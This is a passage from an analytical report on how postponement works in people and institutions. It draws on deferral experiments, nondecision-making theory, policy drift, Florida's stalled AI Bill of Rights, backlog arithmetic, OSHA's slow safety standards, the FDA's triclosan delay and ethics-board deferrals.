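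A 2025 trial with doctors suggests the opposite of the 1995 experiment. RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making* reports that the right number of on-screen suggestions made 402 American primary care physicians more likely to choose a good alternative to the default treatment. With two or more suitable alternatives, 62% of physicians chose one, compared with 44% of those who saw a single alternative. The result is not conclusive, because an extra suggestion may simply have suited the patient better, but it is a reason not to assume that a regulator with three draft rules will wait longer than one with a single draft.

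*The dynamics of deferred decision* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2016) offers a different account of how deferral happens. In its model, a person thinks about the options until the case for one becomes strong enough, and defers if this doesn't happen within a time limit. Bhatia and Mullett designed the model partly to reproduce the older findings about conflict, which are now in doubt. But their own experiment confirmed the relationship they had predicted between how long people take to decide and how often they defer.

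The failed replications are not evidence against O'Donoghue and Rabin's explanation of how a better option can prevent a good one. Their manager easily chooses between the two rules but keeps putting off the work. An experiment in which people choose once and have nothing to do afterwards cannot show whether they would keep making the same plan every week.

### Waiting because a decision is important

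People may sometimes postpone a decision simply because it seems important. Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2015), in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, tested this idea in seven online experiments with American participants, who imagined a decision and said whether they would choose now or wait. The groups compared here differed only in how important the decision was.

| Decision | Participants | What made it more important | Deferred when less important | Deferred when more important |
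|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement plan | 200 | It affected 80% of retirement income instead of 3% | 69% | 87% |
| Retirement plan, with freedom to switch or quit | 302 | As above | 65% | 79% |
| Laptop that might sell out | 305 | No returns, instead of a six-month trial | 21% | 33% |
| Career course | 323 | Huge effect on career instead of almost none | 13% | 25% |
| Apartment | 603 | Two-year stay instead of two months | 49% | 66% |
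| Apartment, with a larger price gap | 607 | As above | 54% | 69% |
| Apartment, with one clearly better | 300 | As above | 40% | 46% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the last. The laptop experiment is weak evidence of a mistake, since someone who cannot return a laptop has good reason to keep looking. The career course experiment is stronger evidence because participants knew that no other courses existed and that no more information would arrive, so waiting a month had no option value. Half of them would also lose a $20 discount by waiting, but this made no significant difference. However, nobody stood to lose real money, and people may be less willing to delay when they do.

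Two of the experiments about apartments also tested the effect of conflict. Some participants saw one apartment, while others also saw a second that was more expensive but slightly better located. Adding the second apartment made people less likely to wait, the opposite of what Tversky and Shafir's theory predicts. Deferral fell from 68% to 47% in one experiment and from 67% to 55% in the other.

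Krijnen and colleagues think people follow a rule of thumb that important decisions should take time. O'Donoghue and Rabin explain the delay differently: higher stakes tempt people into more ambitious plans, which they then put off. But Krijnen and colleagues found that people waited longer even though the options stayed the same. The rule of thumb is often sensible, but it can mislead people when waiting brings no benefit.

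Few people seem to expect that stressing a decision's importance can lead people to postpone it. Krijnen and colleagues asked 100 people what would happen if an expert told a company's employees how important it is to save for retirement. Three-quarters expected more employees to join the retirement plan, and none expected fewer. Those who want quick action on AI often stress how much is at stake. If officials react like the participants in these experiments, that message could make them take longer. Krijnen and colleagues expect it would work better to stress that a decision can be reversed, when that is true.

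### From one manager to an institution

The formula with β and δ is now used to explain weak will, but Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 to describe generations, each of which cares more about itself than about all those that follow. A public body with changing leaders is similar. A minister who expects to leave office soon would face the quarrels over a new AI rule, while a successor might get the credit.

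Short terms explain less than one might expect, though. Suppose the clinic gets a new manager every year, and the benefits of the detailed rule, about $260 a year, begin only after the manager who writes it has left. Even if she is certain that her successor would write it, she will leave it undone only if she discounts everything after her own term by more than about 71%. The first manager kept waiting with a bias of only 10%. A whole year's delay is expensive enough for people to notice. The danger in the model comes from frequent chances to put something off a little longer. If the first manager could work on the rule only every third week, she would write it at the first opportunity, because three weeks is longer than she is willing to wait.

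Staff turnover may do more harm through its effect on how soon people expect to finish. A newly appointed head of department has no broken promises to learn from and can sincerely expect to finish next month, even though three predecessors expected the same. On the other hand, organisations keep minutes. Members who read that they have postponed the same item six times have better evidence of their own tendency to delay than most individuals do, and they can set a deadline.

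Blame seems to be the closest equivalent of an immediate cost. Xiao and colleagues cite research showing that people often regret a bad outcome more when they caused it by acting than when they did nothing. They also mention *omission bias*, a preference for inaction over action, which researchers have also found in language models. An official who signs a rule may hear complaints from companies the next day, but people harmed by the lack of a rule may never learn who could have prevented the harm. In the model, fear of such complaints raises the cost *c*. The clinic manager would write even the simple rule at once at a cost of $10, but if complaints from staff raised the cost above about $27, she would put it off too. Blame can also have the opposite effect, for example after a widely reported accident, when doing nothing becomes harder to defend than acting.

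Applying these findings to institutions is reasoning by analogy, because the experiments described here tested people one at a time, even when they played the part of a commissioner or, like the legislators, held public office. None of the experiments let a committee discuss a question and vote on whether to postpone it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggest that organisations may put more pressure on their members to keep the status quo, but they did not test this.

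Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe one collective choice, made when the West German government had to move a small town to make way for a mine. The government offered the residents dozens of plans for the new town, and they chose a layout very similar to the winding streets of the old one, which had grown up over centuries without any plan. Samuelson and Zeckhauser see this as status quo bias, but the residents may have liked their old streets. The example also doesn't show postponement, because the residents did make a decision.

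The model also leaves out that members of a committee can want different things. The clinic manager wants the rule and fails to write it, but in a committee, some members may want a decision while others are happy to see the question return next month. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that when a person never does a task, an observer can infer little about whether she wants to do it. An observer can infer even less about committee members from the minutes, which will record the same postponement for all of them.

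## Who gains when a question never comes up for decision?

A committee member who likes the existing rule gains from every meeting that ends without a vote. If that member also sets the agenda, the vote may never come, and the minutes need not show that anyone opposed a change. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how often people exercise power this way and whether researchers can detect it.

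### The second face of power

In a 1961 book on New Haven, the political scientist Robert Dahl studied important local decisions to see whose wishes had prevailed. Different groups won on different issues, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that this method misses a second "face" of power. A group can also get its way by stopping others from raising a question that threatens it, so that the question never comes to a vote.

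Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, use the term *nondecision-making* for limiting a community's decisions to "safe" issues. The dominant values, the accepted rules or the existing balance of power keep other grievances from becoming issues. In their example, school administrators in a small town had serious complaints. Rural values dominated the town, few of its leaders were professionals, and by tradition it settled everything by unanimous vote, which gave any opponent a veto. The administrators kept quiet because they expected their complaints to fail.

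Bachrach and Baratz distinguish this from "deciding not to decide". A school board that hears a complaint and puts it off until next year has deferred it, but in this town the board had no complaint to defer. In a 1970 book they widened the term to include the suppression of demands people have openly made.

An institution can keep an open demand from coming to a vote in several ways. Suppose job applicants ask the labour authority from the earlier example to require bias tests for AI hiring tools. The authority can refer the request to a study group with no deadline. It can insist that each complaint name the software involved, which applicants usually don't know. Or it can put the request last on the agenda of a meeting that always runs out of time. All of these have honest uses, since some questions do need study and something has to come last on every agenda.

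Opponents of the tests may be able to keep them from coming up for decision without mentioning them. Jordan-Zachery's encyclopedia entry *Nondecision-Making* describes an indirect form of power in which one group gets an official to do something that makes another group unlikely to get what it wants. For example, an employers' association could ask the authority for a long review of the overtime rules, which would keep the staff who might have worked on AI busy for a year.

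### Can researchers observe a nondecision?

Bachrach and Baratz argued in 1963 that even when an issue never reaches a decision, a researcher can observe the grievance and the customs or procedures that hold it back. They were answering an objection they expected from critics, that nobody can observe something that did not happen.

Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, replied that much of the necessary evidence is difficult or impossible to collect. He also thought Bachrach and Baratz's 1970 definition was so broad that every victory by a decision maker would count as a nondecision. In their research on Baltimore, they had counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions, and a concept that fits such opposite events doesn't explain much about either.

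Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that the concept of nondecisions adds nothing to ordinary research on decisions. If someone deliberately blocks a demand, a researcher can study that choice like any other. Debnam also complained that the term mixes up covert control by particular people with a general bias in a community's customs, a bias that may work against the people in charge. In an example from Wolfinger's notes, most of the leading businessmen in a study of Seattle favoured a proposed law to limit union power but were afraid to support it publicly, and the measure failed.

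In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, Bachrach and Baratz (1975) replied that Debnam's argument was contradictory because it treated the same acts both as observable by the usual methods and as non-events that nobody can observe. But they suspected that their own idea of people's interests was too narrow to explain communities where nobody seems to dissent, even in private.

Their answer defends the claim that researchers can observe such acts, but it doesn't show that the acts need a separate name. Debnam seems right that a chair who shelves a bill has made an ordinary decision. The concept still helps researchers decide where to look, because a researcher who studies only recorded votes will miss the shelved bill. The silent school administrators are a harder case. To show that power kept them quiet, a researcher needs evidence of what they wanted and what they feared, since people also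 keep quiet about things they don't much mind.

### How a chair can block a majority

A legislature's rules usually state who has the power to schedule votes, so that power is easier to study than silence. Suppose three legislators are deciding how strictly to regulate chatbots, on a scale from 0 (no duties) to 10 (very strict duties). The existing law is at 2, and a bill would move it to 5. Each legislator prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal.

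| Legislator | Ideal | Distance from existing law (2) | Distance from bill (5) | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 3 | 1 | 2 | Existing law |
| Member A | 5 | 3 | 0 | Bill |
| Member B | 8 | 6 | 3 | Bill |

The bill would pass two to one. But if only the chair can schedule a vote and never does, the law stays at 2, as if the bill had lost, and no record shows that the chair was in the minority.

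All three legislators, including the chair, would prefer a slightly stricter law, at 3, to the current one at 2. The chair could offer a bill at 3 if the rules barred amendments. If members can amend it, Member A will propose 5 and Member B will agree. The chair then does better by allowing no vote, which leaves all three with a law they like less than 3.

A majority party can do the same to the whole chamber. Suppose the majority party holds 60 of a legislature's 100 seats, and 25 majority members and 35 opposition members support a bill. The bill would pass with 60 votes. But the other 35 majority members oppose it, so if the party's leaders schedule only bills that most of their own members want, it never reaches the floor.

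Many legislatures let members force a vote against the wishes of the chair or the leadership. But members may hesitate to use that power if the same leaders decide what happens to their own bills. Some may also be glad to avoid a vote because voting either way would offend their donors or their voters. The lack of a vote is therefore weak evidence of how the majority would have voted.

### When an old rule stops working

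A rule's effects can change even when someone blocks changes to the rule itself. The political scientist Jacob Hacker uses the term *policy drift* for a change in a policy's effects that results from nobody updating it as the world changes. *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023) gives the American federal minimum wage as an example. It has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and by 2022 inflation had reduced its value by 27.4%. An employer who opposed the minimum wage in 2009 could get some of the effect of a repeal just by preventing an increase.

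Drift can make a rule stricter as well as weaken protections for workers or consumers. *Litigating Policy Drift* also describes a $1,000 limit on individual contributions to election candidates, which lost more than two-thirds of its value to inflation between 1976 and 2002. Drift can also come from a fixed category rather than a fixed number. Independent contractors in the United States do not qualify for unemployment benefits, so the benefits cover a smaller share of workers as more people take jobs through apps.

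AI rules could drift in both ways. Some set fixed computing-power thresholds, which may apply to more developers as computing gets cheaper. If teenagers start to confide in a general assistant that a law about "companion chatbots" doesn't cover, the law protects fewer of them, even though its text hasn't changed.

Drift can also change whether a chair wants a vote. In the example with three legislators, suppose new products fall outside the chatbot law and its real effect drops from 2 to 0. The existing law is now 3 away from the chair's ideal, while the bill is only 2 away, so the chair schedules the vote. A chair whose ideal was 0 would have even more reason to keep blocking. Drift therefore puts pressure on moderate opponents of an update to allow a vote, but it benefits those who wanted no rule at all.

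Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, write that people who profit from an outdated rule often block updates to it, partly because the public is less likely to notice blocking than a repeal. Their main finding, though, is that drift in United States labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, the four areas they examined, led to new groups that spoke for people the old policy served badly. These groups often clashed with the policy's original supporters, who were trying to survive under it.

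Drift also limited what these groups could do. The old policy was still in force, so they had to work around it, usually where their opponents could not block them. These workarounds created new problems and disputes. Congress eventually passed major revisions in health care and welfare, but not in labour law or disability insurance. Because Galvin and Hacker chose only long and serious cases of drift, their study can't show how often smaller ones lead to new groups, although they found a weaker version of the pattern in housing policy.

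Drift can happen without anyone planning it. Galvin and Hacker point out that policymakers may lack the votes to update a rule or may be busy with something else. *Litigating Policy Drift* adds that people disagree about whether a rule is outdated and needs updating or is simply stable. Legislators who do want drift can plausibly deny it, because they only left the law alone.

Opponents can block an update to a policy by using a veto or by keeping the issue off the agenda. In *Policy Drift through Crisis Formation and Attention Shift*, Shpaizman argues that researchers have neglected the second method. She studies Israel's assistance to immigrant scientists and finds that opponents can cause drift by stirring up a crisis, although people often expect a crisis to bring reform. In her account, the crisis makes decision makers concentrate on saving the existing policy, so they don't consider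 whether it still suits the circumstances, and the policy eventually decays.

The same thing could happen at the labour authority. If employers campaigned every year to abolish its small team of inspectors, the team's supporters might spend every year defending its budget. They could win each time and still never get round to asking for inspectors who can test AI tools.

### Stalling or overload?

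A bill can also miss a vote because a legislature has too much to do. An overloaded legislature would probably delay many kinds of business, no matter who gains. Finding out who asked for the delay, whether the same people found time for other matters, and what happened when somebody else took charge can help distinguish overload from deliberate delay.

None of these answers is conclusive on its own. A lobbyist may ask for a delay that the chair had already chosen. Some business moves faster because the law sets a deadline for it. A new chair often arrives after an election, which may also have changed the members and their priorities. The evidence is stronger when the answers agree and when overload would have produced a different pattern.

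### Florida's AI Bill of Rights

In 2026 the speaker of the Florida House of Representatives, Daniel Perez, kept an AI bill from a vote in two sessions. State senator Tom Leek had filed the bill, SB 482, the "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights", in December 2025 with the support of Governor Ron DeSantis, according to Martinez in *Mind the Gap*. It would have banned companion chatbots, which imitate an emotional relationship, from talking to minors without a parent's consent. It would also have required chatbots to remind users that they were not talking to a human. Except in the worst cases, companies would have had 45 days to correct violations before facing fines of $50,000, according to Caputo (2026) in *DeSantis’ AI Bill of Rights clears Senate — but House won’t touch it*.

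The Senate passed the bill by 35 votes to 2 on 4 March, according to the roll call in LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026). By then a matching House bill from Representative Alex Rizo had stalled in a subcommittee. The same day, Perez was asked about a different bill and said that the House would not bring up a bill that had not moved there. Caputo notes that this answer applied to several bills. The explanation is nearly circular, and Rizo had already said that his bill lacked Perez's support, according to Local 10's *AI bill on child safety stalls in Florida House* (2026).

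DeSantis called a special session in April and listed AI among its purposes. The Senate passed the bill again, but the House took up only a new congressional map. Perez said nobody had filed a House bill on AI before the session began (Mitchell, 2026, *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*).

Perez also objected on substance. He believed that the federal government, rather than each state, should make AI policy, and he had "massive concerns" about the state's ability to deal with technology at all. Leek thought the issue too important to wait for Congress, and DeSantis dismissed the House's inaction as "typical political shenanigans". Erin Grall, one of the two senators who voted against the bill in March, thought it protected too little and would give parents a false sense of security, according to Floridian Press' *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval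 Dead*.

Mitchell reports that the White House contacted Perez and his staff to ask him to oppose the bill, and that it put similar pressure on legislators in Missouri, Tennessee and Utah. However, a source close to the House leadership told her publication that Perez was already against it. A political action committee that Mitchell links to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz endorsed Perez in April, but he had already been holding the bill back for weeks, so the endorsement can't explain why he began.

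The House found time for other business. DeSantis published his proposed map only one day before Perez confirmed that the House would work on nothing else, which is good evidence that the House was not overloaded in the special session. The regular session is less clear, because the two chambers had hardly made progress on the budget, the only package they were legally required to pass. Caputo describes the AI bill as one of several that failed because of a feud between the House and the Senate. If so, Perez may have held back the Senate's bills partly as a bargaining tactic, which would be strategic but have little to do with AI.

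Perez's term as speaker ended in November. Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan (2026) report in *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* that his successor, Sam Garrison, promptly urged the House to treat the dangers of AI as urgent, after two years in which it had left the subject to Washington. This suggests that the obstacle was the speaker's view and not the amount of work. But the recent election and further delay in Congress may also explain the change, and Garrison's speech does not commit him to scheduling a vote.

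Overload therefore explains little of what happened, and Perez did not claim otherwise. He openly decided against the bill, and the House never voted on it. Companies that offer companion chatbots gained because Florida's parental consent rule never took effect. People who fear a patchwork of state laws also got what they wanted, for now. Parents who wanted the rule could blame Perez, but they had no roll call to show whether their own representative agreed with him.

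DeSantis complained that no House Republican had filed an AI bill for the special session, though Rizo had sponsored one only months before. Perhaps most members agreed with Perez. Or they may have expected him to ignore any bill they filed and so, like the school administrators, didn't bother.

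## How does a backlog become a refusal?

Florida's AI bill never reached a vote in the House because a speaker who opposed it controlled the schedule. But a question can also go undecided for years in an office where nobody opposes it, because other work always comes first. A *backlog* is the set of matters submitted for decision but not yet decided. If it grows fast enough, the people at the back end up in the same position as if they had been refused.

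### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose the labour authority from the earlier examples can decide 50 complaints a year. Each year it receives 45 urgent complaints about dangerous workplaces and 10 ordinary ones about AI hiring tools, and it always takes the urgent ones first. That leaves time for only 5 ordinary complaints, so the number waiting grows by 5 a year. After ten years, 50 are waiting. The authority takes the oldest ordinary complaints first and still decides only 5 a year, so someone who complains about a hiring tool at that point will wait about ten years.

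The authority's statistics would understate the problem. The ordinary complaints it decides at the end of the tenth year have waited about five years, but the average wait for all the ordinary complaints it decides during the decade is only about two and a half years. That average excludes every complaint still waiting, and most of the complaints it includes arrived when the queue was short.

The operations researcher John Little proved a general rule about queues in 1961, now known as *Little's law*:

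number waiting = arrival rate × average wait

Little's law applies to a queue whose length is roughly stable over the long run. Suppose the authority hires enough staff to decide 55 complaints a year. It can now decide 10 ordinary complaints a year, as many as arrive, so the backlog stops growing. But the backlog still holds 50 complaints, so the average wait is 50 ÷ 10, or five years. To clear the backlog within ten years, the authority would have to decide 60 complaints a year.

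Small increases in urgent work can make a large difference. The table shows the effect if the authority still decides 50 complaints a year and 50 ordinary ones are already waiting.

| Urgent complaints a year | Ordinary complaints decided a year | Yearly growth of the backlog | Wait for a new ordinary complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 5 years |
| 45 | 5 | 5 | 10 years |
| 48 | 2 | 8 | 25 years |
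| 49 | 1 | 9 | 50 years |
| 50 | 0 | 10 | No end |

Once urgent complaints reach 50 a year, the authority never decides another ordinary one. It has not refused any of the ordinary complaints, and its staff can truthfully tell each job applicant that the case is still open, while employers keep using the hiring tools. The same arithmetic applies to requests that AI agents send to a human reviewer.

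This result can occur without anyone intending it, although someone did choose to put dangerous workplaces first, which is easy to defend. The authority could reserve 5 of its 50 decisions for ordinary complaints, but if 50 urgent ones arrive each year, the urgent ones would start to pile up instead. Only more staff, faster work or fewer complaints will shorten the delay overall. Complaints may become fewer because people give up, so a shrinking backlog is weak evidence that an office has started to decide them.

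### Seven years for a safety standard

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety in the United States. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how long OSHA took to issue each of its 58 significant standards from 1981 to 2010 (*Workplace Safety and Health*, 2012). They took between 15 months and about 19 years, and seven years and nine months on average. The slowest, on scaffolds at building sites, took from 1977 to 1996.

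GAO measured how long each standard took from the date OSHA first announced its work in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, or put the standard on its published agenda. The period ended when OSHA published the final rule. GAO interviewed current and former officials and outside experts to find out what caused the delays. The evidence about duration is therefore firmer than the evidence about causes, which rests largely on the judgment of those interviewed.

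One of the three causes they mentioned most often was the growing number of procedures since 1980. OSHA has to show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in every industry it affects, which usually means visiting workplaces whose owners can turn OSHA's staff away. Designing an industry survey and getting it approved takes at least a year, and consulting a panel of small businesses adds about eight months.

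The courts were another cause of delay. Judges uphold an OSHA standard only if "substantial evidence" supports it, a stricter test than most agencies face. Several experts thought OSHA had tried to make its standards immune to challenge because it had lost in court before, although officials denied aiming for that. The fastest of the 58 standards suggests why an agency might be careful. OSHA took 15 months to set or update limits for more than 400 air contaminants, and a court then struck down the whole standard because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk.

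The third cause, shifting priorities, works much like the urgent complaints in the example. The head of OSHA typically serves for about three years, and each new one tends to change the agency's priorities. In the late 1990s, OSHA hurried to finish a standard on ergonomics, which deals with injuries from strain and repeated movement. It assigned nearly 50 full-time staff to the standard instead of the usual five or so, which delayed work on several others. OSHA issued the ergonomics standard a year after proposing it, and Congress then invalidated it.

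At least some of those seven years went to required work. Szymendera (2020) reports in *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* that a timetable OSHA published in 2012 puts the steps from preliminary work to a final rule at 52 to 138 months, so a standard would take more than four years even without postponement. GAO's figures do not separate the months when staff worked on a standard from the months when it sat untouched. The average time rose from 70 months for standards finished in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s, and GAO could not determine why. Standards for which Congress or a court had set a timetable took about half as long.

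The average also has the same weakness as the labour authority's statistics, because it covers only finished standards. When GAO reported, OSHA had been working on standards for silica, a dust that scars the lungs, since 1997 and for beryllium, a toxic metal, since 2000, so the average included neither. OSHA's silica standards were new in 2016 (Congressional Research Service, 2016, *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace*), and its beryllium rule appeared in January 2017 (OSHA, 2020). Counting from GAO's starting dates, they took about 19 and 17 years. Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, told Congress that these two and a standard on walking surfaces each took 20 years (Barab, 2025, *Testimony of Jordan Barab*). Three standards are too few to establish a new average, but they show that the old one could leave out delays of nearly two decades.

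### Still waiting for a heat standard

The government's own research institute for workplace safety has recommended a heat standard since 1972. OSHA proposed one in August 2024, then collected comments and held hearings, but had taken no further action by August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Regulation of Employee Exposure to Heat* (2026). Heat at work killed 48 people in the United States in 2024, and an average of 42 a year from 2011 to 2024.

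Without a heat standard, workers still have some protection, but less than a standard would give them. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA enforced this duty with about 2,400 heat-related inspections a year from 2022 to 2025. Officials told GAO that such cases take a lot of resources, because they have to show that the industry recognises the hazard and that the employer failed to take reasonable precautions. Under a specific standard, employers would know in advance what to do. According to Garza (2026), in *Congress may kill the federal heat rule before OSHA can*, the proposed standard would require a safety plan that takes effect when the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, reaches 80°F, and further measures above 90°F.

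In an emergency, OSHA can set a temporary standard, which changes the default while it works on a permanent one. It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down five of them, at least in part. It had issued no others by the time of GAO's report. For the last of the nine, OSHA estimated that six months of stricter asbestos limits would eventually save at least 80 lives, but the court found the estimate too uncertain. In 2011 OSHA received a petition for an emergency standard on heat.

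A two-year wait after an OSHA proposal is not unusual, since the standards in GAO's study took an average of three years and three months from that point. But this proposal came 52 years after the first recommendation. In August 2026 the Labor Department said that OSHA was reviewing comments. That may well be true, but outsiders have little way to check, because OSHA can abandon a standard by simply stopping work on it, without announcing that it has done so.

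Some opponents of the standard would prefer an open refusal. In July 2026 a House committee voted along party lines for a bill that would stop OSHA from finishing the standard. The bill's sponsor, Representative Mark Messmer, calls the standard unnecessary and burdensome for employers, and says states can make their own rules. Garza points out that Texas and Florida have barred their cities and counties from making such rules. If the full House voted on the bill, workers would at least learn where their representatives stood, which they can't learn from the delay.

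### The soap that stayed on sale

Triclosan is a germ-killing chemical that came onto the market in the 1960s for use in hospitals. Manufacturers later added it to consumer soap, toothpaste, toys and clothing. Because antibacterial soap is legally a drug in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to determine whether its ingredients were safe and effective. This was part of a broad review of non-prescription drugs already on sale by 1972.

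The FDA's *Safety and Effectiveness of Consumer Antiseptics* (2016) describes the agency's 1978 notice as "tentative conclusions" with proposed tests of effectiveness. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, describes it as a proposal to keep triclosan and similar chemicals out of antibacterial soap. The FDA did not finalize the notice, so the soaps stayed on sale and their market "exploded", as NRDC's *What the Triclosan Victory Means and Doesn't Mean* puts it. The FDA published another proposal in 1994 and did not finalize that one either. A 2004 study found triclosan in the urine of 75% of Americans, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Bans Common Chemicals in Antibacterial Soaps*.

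NRDC sued in July 2010, arguing that the FDA had unreasonably delayed its decision. Much of the dispute that followed was about whether NRDC had the right to sue. A district court ruled in January 2011 that it did not and dismissed the case. In March 2013 an appeals court revived the part about triclosan, but not the part about a related chemical, triclocarban. That July the FDA agreed to give the court a nonbinding timetable. In November the two sides agreed to a binding one in a *consent decree*, a settlement that a court can enforce.

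*FDA Enters Into Consent Decree* (Karst, 2013) lists the decree's terms. For consumer soaps, the FDA had to publish a new proposal by 16 December 2013, leave time for comments and new data, and publish a final rule by 15 September 2016. The agency had later deadlines for antiseptics used in health care and for hand sanitisers. Every six months it had to report to the court and to NRDC on what it had done and what it would do next.

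The FDA published the final rule on consumer soaps on 6 September 2016, nine days early. Nobody had given the agency enough evidence that triclosan or 18 other ingredients, including triclocarban, prevented infections better than plain soap and water, or that using them every day for years was safe. Companies had one year to stop selling consumer soaps that contained them.

The four tests from the beginning of this report give a fairly clear answer for most of this period. The default favoured the manufacturers, who could go on selling the soaps for as long as the question stayed open. The FDA also had the power to decide. Its review covered many other drugs, so it may have been short of staff, but once it had a deadline it finished in under three years. (The deadline may have taken staff away from other work, as a reserved place in a queue does.)

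The test about learning is harder to apply, because scientists did learn a good deal while the FDA waited. New data suggested that the body absorbs more of these ingredients than people had thought, and that widespread use might help bacteria become resistant. Such findings could justify reopening a decision or changing its grounds. They do not explain why the FDA made no final decision for 38 years, especially since it had proposed tests of effectiveness in 1978 and still lacked adequate evidence in 2016. Manufacturers could sell the soap without studies, so they had little reason to pay for ones that might hurt them.

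Waiting also made a ban more expensive, because more products now contained the chemicals. The FDA estimated that companies would spend between $106 million and $403 million on new recipes and labels. But the FDA could still impose the ban, and some companies had already begun to drop triclosan, largely because Minnesota had passed its own ban. The postponement therefore acted as permission for decades, but not permanently. No later rule could undo people's past use of the soap or the release of triclosan into lakes and rivers.

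Nobody knows how much harm the delay did. Studies of triclosan's effects on human health gave mixed results, and the FDA could not put a dollar value on the benefits of its rule. This uncertainty was arguably a reason to give the soaps low priority, and the FDA could reasonably have cited it in a formal decision to leave them on sale until better evidence arrived. Buyers would then have learned that nobody had shown the soaps to work better than plain soap.

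In the 2016 rule, the FDA also postponed its decision on three other ingredients so that companies could finish studying them. These ingredients could stay in soap in the meantime, and manufacturers were already using them to replace triclosan. This deferral was better justified than the old one, because the FDA named the missing evidence and companies had promised to supply it. But NRDC complained that the FDA had set no deadline for its own decision.

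### When an ethics board defers a study

For studies on human subjects, the default is usually the opposite. Researchers normally need approval from an ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, before they can begin, so a delayed decision also delays the study. Many boards can formally "defer" or "table" a proposal instead of approving or rejecting it. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects*, which describes a network of American genetics projects, defines a deferral as postponing the review so that someone can make corrections or take other action. After a deferral, the researchers often have to act next.

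Boards vary widely in how often they defer applications. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* reports that the ethics committee at one Thai university deferred about 13% of clinical studies between 2010 and 2013 and turned down 2%. Another analysis of the same committee, *Ethical issues in research involving minority populations*, found that it had deferred 8 of 291 submissions, or 2.7%. A committee in Kyrgyzstan sent 3 of 138 applications back for reconsideration from 2018 to 2022 and rejected none (*Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*). Committees also use different labels for these outcomes. *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity* reports that an Italian committee rejected 2.4% of 822 proposals, while 17% needed more than one re-evaluation.

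Outright rejection is rare in all these places, so researchers whose studies are not approved are usually asked for changes. Such requests appear to delay approval by weeks. In French figures from 1994, the median time to approval was 16 days for studies approved without changes, 27 days when the committee asked for minor changes, and 48 days when it asked for major ones (*The activity of French Research Ethics Committees*).

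Researchers cause part of the wait. At a committee in Mozambique, approval took 56 days on average. The committee took 16 days to hold its first review, 7 to send its comments and 3 to approve the study once it had a reply, but researchers took 36 days to reply (*Research ethics review at University Eduardo Mondlane (UEM)/Maputo Central Hospital, Mozambique (2013–2016)*). When a second committee also had to review the study, the average rose to 161 days. These averages leave out 47 of the 309 proposals, which were still pending, so they probably understate the wait, as OSHA's averages did.

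Some studies never come back for approval. The French committees rejected 16 proposals, while researchers withdrew 48 before approval. One of the three Kyrgyz applications also never returned. *Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research (NACR)* examined studies at Northwestern University that closed without enrolling anyone. Of the 94 that had gone before the full board, the board had deferred 23 at first submission. These figures don't prove that deferral caused the studies to end. Researchers also withdraw because they lose funding or interest, and the Northwestern figure means little unless we know what share of successful studies the board also deferred.

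An approval that comes too late can have the same effect as a refusal. A doctor quoted in *How ethics committees and requirements are structuring health research in the Philippines* described a hospital that meant to join an international trial. By the time its ethics board approved the study, the trial was about to close, and the hospital withdrew.

The case for careful review is that a deferral can protect participants and save the study. The Thai committee deferred studies when its members agreed that they needed "major and critical changes". It commented on the methods of more than 90% of clinical studies and on the number of participants in about half. A badly designed trial can expose people to risk without producing useful knowledge, and an injury may be permanent, whereas researchers can often start a few weeks later. In such cases a deferral has option value, and it is kinder to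 the researchers than a rejection.

This defence is weaker when a long review changes nothing. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* tracked two proposals sent to many German boards. No board objected to either, but the time to a final vote ranged from 0 to 130 days. The boards were reading the same proposals, so differences that large probably had more to do with how each board worked than with the risks of the research. Some of that time may still have gone into useful checking, since a board can't know beforehand that it will find nothing wrong. In Canada, several boards approved a care-improvement project without asking for changes. Its researchers argue in *Ethics review as a component of institutional approval* that the added delay and cost can themselves be an "unethical barrier", because patients go without the improvement.

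Researchers still disagree about how much ethics boards slow down medicine. In a 2026 exchange, a critic named Tsan said there was "no evidence" that they delay clinical trials. The reply, *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, cites a large study in which the median time from the first planning call to a central board's approval was 216 days. But that count starts before the board has anything to read, so it probably includes at least some of the researchers' own preparation time. In the American genetics network, research teams spent an average of 100 days preparing their applications, and approval then took 39 business days.

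Ethical review does not have to involve long waits. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* reports that committees in the United Kingdom must give an opinion within 60 days and consistently do. That does not show whether their opinions are as careful as those of slower boards.

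## When do courts treat delay as a decision?

People can usually challenge a refusal in court, but someone whose case is still pending may have nothing to challenge. Courts normally review an agency's decisions only once they are final, so an agency that never decided could escape review. To prevent this, American judges can treat the agency's silence as a refusal and examine the reasons for it, or accept that the agency has not decided and order it to decide. They used both approaches in a long dispute about the insecticide DDT.

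### The Secretary's silence on DDT

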